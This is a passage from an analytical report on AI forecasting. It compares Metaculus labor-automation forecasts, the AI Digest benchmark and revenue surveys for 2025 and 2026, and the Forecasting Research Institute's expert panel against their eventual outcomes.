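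Some of that gap arises because the difference between two medians is not the median difference, especially when both distributions have tails that run into the next century, and because the higher threshold adds some time. But the two sets of forecasters are also different people, who don't seem to expect the same future. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at...* (2020) had a third group, who gave a 58% chance to growth of at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Subtracting one headline date from another gives a much longer lag than forecasters give when asked for it directly.

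### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

The growth thresholds are so high that the questions about them may not resolve for decades. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* covers more ordinary outcomes, and sooner ones: American employment, wages, hours, degrees and company sizes in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Metaculus launched it in April 2026 with philanthropic partners Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation.

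The forecasts come from a tournament of 93 questions that an organizer posting as christian (2026) announced on April 7 in *Labor Automation Tournament*. The prizes total $35,000: $5,000 for well-reasoned comments, $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for accuracy on later ones, payable in 2036. Five professional forecasters with strong records take part and must explain their reasoning. The questions about occupations resolve on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual employment statistics, with the 2025 job categories held fixed so that a reclassification isn't counted as a job loss.

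At the launch, Metaculus reported that forecasters expected total employment to fall by around 3% by 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2025), the official outlook at the time, projected growth of 3.1% from 2024 to 2034. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), released that August, raised this slightly to 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, or 5.9 million more jobs.

As of December 5, 2026, the statistics page of Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) showed a median forecast of no change in employment by 2027, a 0.9% fall by 2030 and a 2.2% fall by 2035. From the bureau's 2025 total of 170.3 million jobs, a 2.2% fall would be a loss of about 3.8 million, leaving employment nearly ten million jobs below the government's projection.

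The Hub's front page gives a different set of medians: a rise of 1% by 2027, then falls of 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. The same numbers stood there in June and in December. Metaculus revises the page's text only when the forecasts change significantly, so they are probably left over from an earlier date. The statistics page carries a date and is the better source. It also allows a comparison with Metaculus' figures for June 5:

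| Forecast for 2035 | Median, June 5, 2026 | Median, December 5, 2026 | Range, December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, change from 2025 | −2.0% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Labor share of national income | 57.1% | 55.7% | 51.0% to 60.3% |
| Labor productivity, change from 2025 | +25.1% | +27.5% | +17.5% to +40.2% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 4.8% | 3.9% | 2.2% to 7.0% |
| Workers who use AI daily | 67.1% | 66.9% | 50.1% to 79.3% |

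The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The December median forecasts for 2030 were a labor share of 57.8%, a 15.4% rise in productivity and long-term unemployment of 2.8%.

These forecasts imply a noticeable change but not a transformation. A productivity gain of 27.5% over ten years is about 2.5% a year. The medians for 2030 and 2035 imply that productivity growth will slow from 2.9% a year in the first five years to 2.0% in the next five. Different numbers of people answered for the two dates, so the slowdown may only reflect who took part. Still, the slowdown is hard to reconcile with the general AI question, whose median date is the end of 2030.

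The employment forecasts conflict more directly with the platform's AGI questions. In late October 2026, 28 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 39.7% for the share of Americans with jobs five years after AGI. The share has been about 60% in recent years, so even with some population growth this would mean about 30% fewer jobs. Forecasters on the general AI question gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by November 2030, five years before the end of 2035. If AGI means the same thing in both questions, the two forecasts together imply about a one-in-four chance that employment will be down by 30% or more around the end of 2035. The Hub's forecast gives the same chance to a fall of 11% or more.

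At least one of those forecasts must be badly off, whether it's the date of general AI, the effect of AGI on jobs or the Hub's own number. Different people answered each question, so nobody can trace the disagreement to its source.

### How much of the forecast is about AI

The employment question doesn't mention AI, and Metaculus acknowledges that AI is not the only possible cause of the decline. It treats the official projection as a rough picture of a future with little or no AI, so that the gap between the forecast and the projection would mostly reflect AI. But the projection already includes some effects of AI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI's electricity use to create jobs at utilities, and demand for AI systems and consulting to create more in technical services.

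The Hub itself provides a better baseline. In one version of Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be in...*, forecasters assume that AI benchmark scores stagnate, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. On December 5, their median forecast for 2035 was a 0.7% rise in employment. The main forecast was 2.9 percentage points lower, and that difference is a crude estimate of the effect of further AI progress. The official government projection was 2.8 points higher than the stagnation forecast, so about half of the gap between Metaculus and the government has nothing to do with future advances in AI.

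Part of that half may come from the spread of existing AI, and part from causes unrelated to AI. Metaculus lists a drop in birth rates among the key factors for its main employment question. Recession could be another cause, and Metaculus tests this with a version of the question that assumes positive GDP growth. On December 5, the 2035 median for that version was a fall of 1.2%, one point smaller than in the main forecast. Differences of a point or so deserve little weight, since 41 people answered that version, 48 answered the one on stagnation and 61 answered the main question.

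### What −4% leaves out

Two forecasters could both arrive at the front page's figure of −4% for 2035 as their average forecast, but for different reasons. One might think there is only a 20% chance that AI will be able to replace workers on a large scale by then, but that employment would fall by 20% if it could. The other might put the chance at 80% but expect employment to fall by only 5%, because employers would move slowly. Both expect no change in employment if AI can't replace workers on that scale.

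Suppose that in 2029 a company demonstrates a system that clearly has the ability. The forecaster who doubted AI should move from −4% to −20%, but the one who doubted employers should move only to −5%. A government that had planned around −4% would want to know which forecaster's reasoning it had relied on. That reasoning might also affect its policies in the meantime, because slow adoption would leave time to retrain people after the technology arrives. Fast adoption would not, however late the technology came.

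The forecasters' written reasons confirm that doubts about both capability and adoption affect their forecasts. One expects little effect on jobs in the short run "because of limitations of the technology and slow AI adoption". Patrick Molgaard, one of the professionals, thinks adoption will be slow because new AI-first companies will need several years to displace established ones, and he cites how long photo-processing jobs took to disappear. In the same rationale, he predicts that capability will also be a limit, since many jobs will have a long tail of tasks that AI takes a while to learn.

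Another forecaster expects few losses by 2030, because many jobs will still need a person for some step, and then "mass unemployment" by 2035 as AI improves. This forecaster's doubts about 2035 are that a public backlash or a technical obstacle might slow AI down. Ľuboš Saloky, another of the professionals, forecasts a fall of about 11% by 2035 once people who have given up looking for work are included, reasoning that AI saves labor and favors the owners of capital. A median across such views therefore combines forecasts made for different reasons. Frazier and Turan (2026), discussing the Hub in *Scaling Laws* that April, added political power, regulation and licensing to the factors that will decide what happens to jobs.

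Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between March and October 2026, the median date for general AI came nearly two years closer, but between June and December the 2035 employment forecast fell by only 0.2 points. Forecasters may now expect capable AI sooner but a longer wait for its effects, which would be important news about the lag. Or the Hub's participants may have expected rapid progress all along and seen no reason to revise their forecasts. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

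The Hub does have a question about the share of American workers who use AI daily. That share was 15% in May 2026, and the December median forecasts are 52% for 2030 and 67% for 2035. Forecasters therefore expect most workers to use AI every day while nearly all of them keep their jobs. But even slight daily use counts, so the question measures how widely AI spreads and not how much work it takes over.

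The stagnation question comes closest to pairing capability with impact, because forecasters predict what happens to jobs if AI's capabilities stay fixed. But it has no accompanying forecast of how likely stagnation is. It also leaves room for some kinds of progress. Forecasters note that today's models could become much cheaper and that people will learn to get more out of them. Metaculus' companion question on stagnant AI funding mixes capability and adoption even more, since its key factors include both continued AI development and slower adoption.

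### A partner for the warehouse question

The Hub's forecast for manual laborers and freight movers shows how a paired question could help. Researchers usually rate these jobs as having low exposure to AI because they are physical. On June 5, 2026, the median forecast was 2.1% growth by 2030 and a 3.5% decline by 2035. Six months later, it was a 1.8% decline by 2030 and a 6.5% decline by 2035.

Forecasters became more pessimistic, and the key factors on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers...* include several possible reasons. Humanoid and four-legged robots are not ready for mass use, but military funding is speeding up their development. Leasing could make them affordable to many firms, though unions may slow their adoption. Readers can't tell from the question which of these factors changed.

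The general AI question would be a poor capability question to pair here, even though it includes a robotics task. Assembling one model car is weak evidence that a robot can lift boxes all day, and the question's date also depends on a Turing test. A benchmark made of short tasks would not be much better. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that using benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs is fundamentally flawed, even when experts have built the tasks to be realistic. The test should have the AI do the real job for a sustained period.

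One possible version, invented here, is "Will a robotic system complete an eight-hour shift of unloading and stacking mixed freight by December 31, 2033, at 90% or more of the speed of the site's own workers?" The trial takes place in a working warehouse that the manufacturer neither owns nor has modified. The organizers choose the freight, and nobody steers the robots remotely. The robots must break freight no more often than human workers do, and their full hourly cost, including the lease, power and supervision, must not exceed the cost of employing people for the same work.

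Because the capability question includes a cost limit, cheaper leasing counts as a gain in capability, and any remaining delay would be due to habits, contracts, unions and regulation. The question's deadline is two years before the date of the employment figure, which gives warehouses some time to respond.

Metaculus or a partner would also have to commit to holding the trial every year and inviting manufacturers to enter. Otherwise robots might be able to pass without anyone having tested them, as happened with *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the organizers fail to hold the trial in the final year and no robot has passed before then, the question should be void, because the lack of a trial wouldn't show that robots would have failed it.

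Each forecaster would then estimate the probability that a robot passes, the change in employment by 2035 if one does, and the change if none does. A forecaster impressed by a new robot would raise the probability of a pass. One who had seen a union win a ban on robots at a large employer would keep that probability the same but expect a smaller fall in employment if a robot passes.

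## The AI Digest surveys: benchmark and revenue forecasts that have resolved

Most of the Metaculus questions on jobs and growth will stay open for years. AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey at the end of 2024 with a deadline a year away, so its forecasts of capability and uptake have already resolved. The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but the median forecast for the revenue of three leading AI companies was about half the true figure.

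### The forecasters and their questions

AI Digest designed the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most of them came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. A few well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, which probably brought in some of their followers.

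The respondents were an unusual group. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey's definition of HLMI excludes physical work, unlike the one in the AI Impacts surveys, but includes the cost condition that the AI Futures Project's shorter definition omits.

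The survey had eleven questions, all optional. Five were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public concern. Like the benchmark questions, the risk questions are about capability, because a model can reach a higher risk level before anyone has used it to do harm. That leaves two questions about impact, and only the one on revenue measures uptake. Epoch AI discusses the risk questions together with these two as the half of the survey about real-world impact.

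| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: 500 fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: 40 tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
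| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column covers the 111 to 149 respondents per question who added a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The benchmark ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average, very close to the intended 80%. The revenue ranges did worst. Comparing how often the ranges contained the result is fairer than comparing the sizes of the errors, because most benchmark scores can't go above 100% and revenue has no ceiling. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication and may have calculated that row's percentage before the correction.

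### How good the capability forecasts were

The median FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a percentage point, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median afterward was about 10 points too high, so the errors offset each other in the combined median.

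Some of the results are also rough. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 72.6% and the earlier 24.5% aren't fully comparable. A small gap between forecast and result therefore means little on either benchmark.

Cybench was the biggest miss among the benchmarks, at 20 points. The organizers had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which suggests that the outdated figure explains about half the error. Epoch AI adds that some respondents failed to extrapolate the existing trend, and that many thought companies would be reluctant to publish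 high scores on a hacking test.

Accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence for the respondents' timelines. AI Futures Project staff noted that a naive reading would put HLMI on track for 2030 because the benchmark forecasts were about right. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for real work. RE-Bench problems, for example, come with quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once. People who disagree about how well RE-Bench represents real research could still both forecast a score of about 1.1 on it.

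### Four questions that depended on OpenAI

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities using its Preparedness Framework, which originally had four risk areas, each rated low, medium, high or critical. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a higher level of pre-safeguard risk in each area. Companies can also use such levels to trigger safeguards.

| Risk area | Increase in question | Median probability | Result |
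|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The persuasion question was void because OpenAI dropped that category when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the weapons question to be void too, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. The organizers eventually resolved it as yes because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original definition. If a question depends on a company's own categories, the company can make it unanswerable by revising them.

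Under the original definition, a model was high risk for weapons if it either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and they may well have been right, but the second alone was enough to qualify.

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had slightly higher squared error than a forecast of 50% on each would have had. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the benchmark results alone would overstate how well the group forecast capability.

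### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Respondents forecast the sum of the annualized revenues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would publicly report by the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The organizers left out companies such as Google and Microsoft because outsiders can't easily separate their AI revenue from their other revenue.

The $4.7 billion starting point was out of date. It combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, about $1 billion that Anthropic expected to reach by the end of that year, and $100 million for xAI. Epoch AI later put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

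| Starting point | Growth in 2025 | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion, as given to respondents | 3.4 times, as the median implies | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 3 times | $19.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | About 4.8 times, the actual growth | $30.4 billion |

If respondents had applied the growth implied by the median forecast to the corrected figure, the forecast would have been $5.8 billion higher. The outdated starting point therefore explains about 40% of the $14.4 billion error, and growth that almost nobody expected explains the rest.

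Respondents might also have forecast the companies' total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than the annualized figure for December, but this probably explains little of the error. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had misread the question. Her forecast of $17 billion was close to the total for the year, but she thinks she reached it by multiplying the $4.7 billion by a growth factor, so she would have given the same answer if she had read the question correctly.

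Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world measures partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. Yet the survey's background notes contained enough data for a better revenue forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 2.25-fold in eight months, from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that pace, it would reach $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million to about $1 billion in fifteen months, and would reach $6.3 billion by the same date at that pace. With xAI unchanged, the total is $24.6 billion, which reduces the forecast error by more than half.

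This extrapolation is easier to choose in hindsight. OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, so someone extrapolating from those two months would have expected much slower growth. But treating the companies separately helps because their growth rates differ. Epoch AI later estimated that revenue grew 3.4 times a year at OpenAI and 10 times a year at Anthropic. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate rises, and a single growth factor based on the past will be too low.

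Forecasters who could revise their answers eventually got much closer. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported...* (2024) used the same question. Its median early in 2025 was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's, and the Metaculus estimate later rose to $29.8 billion. Only seven people had answered at the earlier date and 13 at the later one. The estimate probably rose more because of new revenue reports than because of better judgment, but the change shows why it is useful to let forecasters update their answers.

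Like the survey, the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, underestimated revenue and overestimated benchmark scores. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $18 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. These forecasts are not independent of the survey, because some of the same people worked on both.

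### Right about capability, wrong about uptake

In these surveys, forecasters with short timelines were roughly right about most benchmarks but expected far too little revenue, even though people who follow AI closely often worry that such forecasters will exaggerate its economic effects. But they overestimated public concern, with a median forecast of 2% that was about three times too high. Some of those who gave much higher figures expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue. So no single correction, such as "expect less impact than AI enthusiasts do", would have fixed both forecasts. One revenue figure from one year is a small sample, but it shows that forecasters can be accurate about capability without being accurate about uptake.

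The revenue question also resolved as fast as the benchmark questions. The survey closed in January 2025, and the answer depended on revenue at the end of December 2025. Impact questions are often slow to resolve because they concern productivity, employment or growth, which change slowly and have many causes. Uptake, by contrast, can change by a factor of five in a year, and companies or journalists report it within weeks. However, revenue is a weak measure of what customers gain from the product.

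The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says models are becoming more impressive at the rate that forecasters with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the rate that those with long timelines expect. The survey results can partly test this claim, and Epoch AI thinks they largely support it, with revenue as a possible exception.

That seems generous to Patel. The first half of his remark fits the benchmark results, though people with longer timelines forecast those about equally well. The second half is about usefulness, which the survey measures only through revenue, and revenue grew faster than people with short timelines predicted. Slow growth in public concern doesn't support the second half either, since people can find a product useful without thinking it a national problem.

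Patel has a better defense if "useful" means able to do a whole job, since the best Remote Labor Index score in October 2025 was only 2.5%. Revenue may have come from customers paying for help with parts of their work, or for experiments that came to nothing, while models still couldn't replace a worker. But nobody in the survey forecast the Remote Labor Index, so there is no way to tell whether people with long timelines expected a score near 2.5%.

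### The 2026 survey so far

The second survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed on January 25, 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. One question is about the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score that Epoch AI reports by December 31. Another uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organization METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time.

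Under the rules for both questions, an AI system's score counts only if the computing power for a task costs no more than paying a person to do it equally well. This excludes results that no employer could afford, but both questions still measure capability.

Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026, and traders on Manifold bet on copies of two of the survey's questions. Her forecasts and the Manifold odds both show what informed people expected early in the year, though neither is the survey's median.

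| Measure | Start of 2026 | Early forecasts | Latest reading | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI score | 154 | Cotra: 169; Manifold: about 174 | 174 in November | Not yet resolved |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | Cotra: 24 hours; Manifold: doubling about every 3.9 months | About 12 hours in March; harder to measure since | Not yet resolved |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | Cotra: $110 billion | About $131 billion, without xAI | Not yet resolved |

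The Manifold figures are midpoints calculated from traders' odds. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* considered 170 to 175 the most likely range, with a 28% probability. The current record is in that range, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. A stronger model could still raise the highest score before the deadline, and the rules also let the organizers include models released in 2026 but scored later.

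The time-horizon question is about how fast the horizon doubles. A trader explains the calculation on the page for Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. Each time a model sets a new record, the organizers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons of all record-setters from the previous twelve months, and the slope gives the doubling time. The trader calculated that the answer would have been 3.7 months even if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, early in the year.

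Using the doubling time was sensible because the horizons themselves have become hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and often had to estimate how long people would take to do them. Cotra, who now works at METR, already considered her 24-hour forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, confirmed that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure.

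An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also supports the choice. It tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks remains untested. If they were, the doubling time could be wrong too.

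Revenue has again grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. It suggests that around the end of 2025, coding agents may have become good enough to set off a burst of demand, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. If so, growth could slow once most of the likely customers have signed up, even if models keep improving.

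OpenAI may already be an example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Yet its newest model was level with the best in the world. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, according to a securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The two figures add up to about $131 billion, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, would add little.

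That total depends on whose figures the organizers accept. In late September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. At almost the same time, EconoTimes put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion. The two measures differ, and a company might count signed contracts in one but not the other, although neither report explains the gap. The higher figure brings the total to about $151 billion. The companies also account for sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

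Both totals are above Cotra's median of $110 billion and well inside her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. She called her median roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. If the current readings hold, she will have guessed too low on both capability and uptake. The ECI record is five points above her forecast, which is about four months of progress at the pace she started from. At the growth rate her median implies, revenue of $131 billion is less than two months ahead of her forecast, and $151 billion is about three months ahead. In 2025 she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

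## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: one panel forecasting capability, adoption and effects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people about once a month what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and what it will change, whereas AI Digest's respondents forecast capability and revenue once, a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The median expert forecast has been too low on several capability questions, in one case within weeks of the experts answering. Over the panel's first nine months, experts also came to expect AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society. It is still hard to tell whether capability and impact forecasts move together, because the first question the institute repeated was about impact, and it did not repeat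 a capability question alongside it.

### Who answers, and how

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and reports its first three waves. In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population.

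Each wave has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. For most quantities, they give their 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile estimates. The institute can therefore separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. Across the first three waves, these two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation.

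The experts who accepted differed from the full group the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. Answers also differed little by profession, and the economists were no more sceptical than the computer scientists. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, only 7.8% of comparisons between the four expert groups showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce.

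The questions fall into five categories: inputs (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, adoption, impacts, and scenarios that bundle many outcomes together. In the first three waves, the institute did not tie any adoption question to a level of capability, so readers have to match the questions up themselves.

### Capability and uptake forecasts side by side

The table has two capability questions and two uptake questions from the first three waves. The middle half of experts is the range of their median forecasts without the lowest and highest quarters.

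| Question | Kind | Starting point shown to panelists | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | Capability | 19% | 75% | 60% to 90% | 50% |
| Chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | Capability | One of seven solved, without AI | 60% | 30% to 81% | Similar to experts |
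| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | Uptake | 2% | 18% | 9% to 30% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | Uptake | 0.27% | 20% | 10% to 40% | 12% |

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Where they differed they usually expected less, most strikingly on driverless cars, where their median was 8%.

The work-hours forecast needs care because panelists were given an incorrect baseline. They read that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of work hours, a range from a survey-based study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and that the average of this range was 2.0%. Its midpoint is about 3.4%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. A later version put the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, and they now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline for November 2024.

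The median forecast of 18% is therefore nine times the figure panelists saw, but only 4.4 times the corrected one. If panelists made their forecasts by multiplying the figure they saw, the same ninefold growth from 4.1% would have given 37%, which is higher than three-quarters of their forecasts. If they instead based their estimates on how they pictured a typical office in 2030, the error made little difference. AI Digest's revenue question had the same weakness.

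A forecast that AI will assist 18% of work hours also implies substantial use. Metaculus forecasters expect 52% of American workers to use AI daily by 2030. If those workers accounted for all the assisted hours, AI would be helping them for about a third of their working time. But the share of assisted hours doesn't measure how much faster or better the work gets done, so the effect on output would remain unknown even if the forecast were correct.

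The panel's forecast for jobs was mild by comparison. The median expert expected employment in six white-collar occupations, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers, to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of experts expected a fall of 4% or more. Murphy and colleagues note that they did not ask how much of the slowdown AI would cause, so the gap of nearly five points is not an estimate of AI's effect.

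### Capability forecasts that events have overtaken

The first FrontierMath deadline was the end of 2025. The median expert forecast a score of 31%, and AI Digest resolved its own question on the benchmark at 40.7%. The typical expert had given a one-in-four chance to a score above 41.3%, slightly higher than that result. AI Digest's respondents had given a median forecast of 40% months earlier. Some of them had seen the higher score that OpenAI announced for its o3 model, while LEAP's panelists saw Epoch AI's best measured score of 19%, so different starting points may again explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

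The forecast for 2030 has fared worse. The median expert expected a model to solve three-quarters of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers only by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra can presumably do so already, since it scored 98% on the hardest tier. LEAP's question excludes that tier and resolves on the scores Epoch AI reports for the easier ones.

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader commented under the post that the four best earlier models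 had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no AI had solved before.

In the same wave, the median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040. That is roughly the current share, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. If hard programming problems are a good proxy for junior engineers' work, experts should change that forecast after seeing GPT-5.2's score, but the score matters less if companies hire juniors mainly to train future seniors. The score came out after the survey, so we can't tell from the answers which view the panel holds.

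Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic tenth of experts put the chance by 2027 at about 45% or more. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI effectively met this condition.

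The question could still formally resolve "no" for 2027. To resolve "yes", it needs a credible report from the Clay institute by the deadline that AI has solved the problem, or that people have solved it with substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay institute also waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many of the more skeptical panelists gave this rule as a reason for their low forecasts. LEAP's wording doesn't strictly require an award, but an institute that won't award the prize before late 2028 might be slow to call the problem solved. Capability questions can also resolve late when they depend on an institution's verdict.

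### The 2030 scenarios and what panelists estimated

LEAP's broadest capability question describes three scenarios for the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Under moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator that can do nearly all such jobs that take a person up to five days. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people in most fields, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in weeks or months. Panelists are asked to consider capability, not adoption, and to count an ability only if it is reliable and costs no more than a human professional.

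Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists, surveyed at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. When the institute first released the results on November 10, 2025, it reported these estimates as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

Bouchard (2025) objected to this reporting in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post written four days after the release and extended over the following weeks. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" has not said how likely rapid progress is, just as predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

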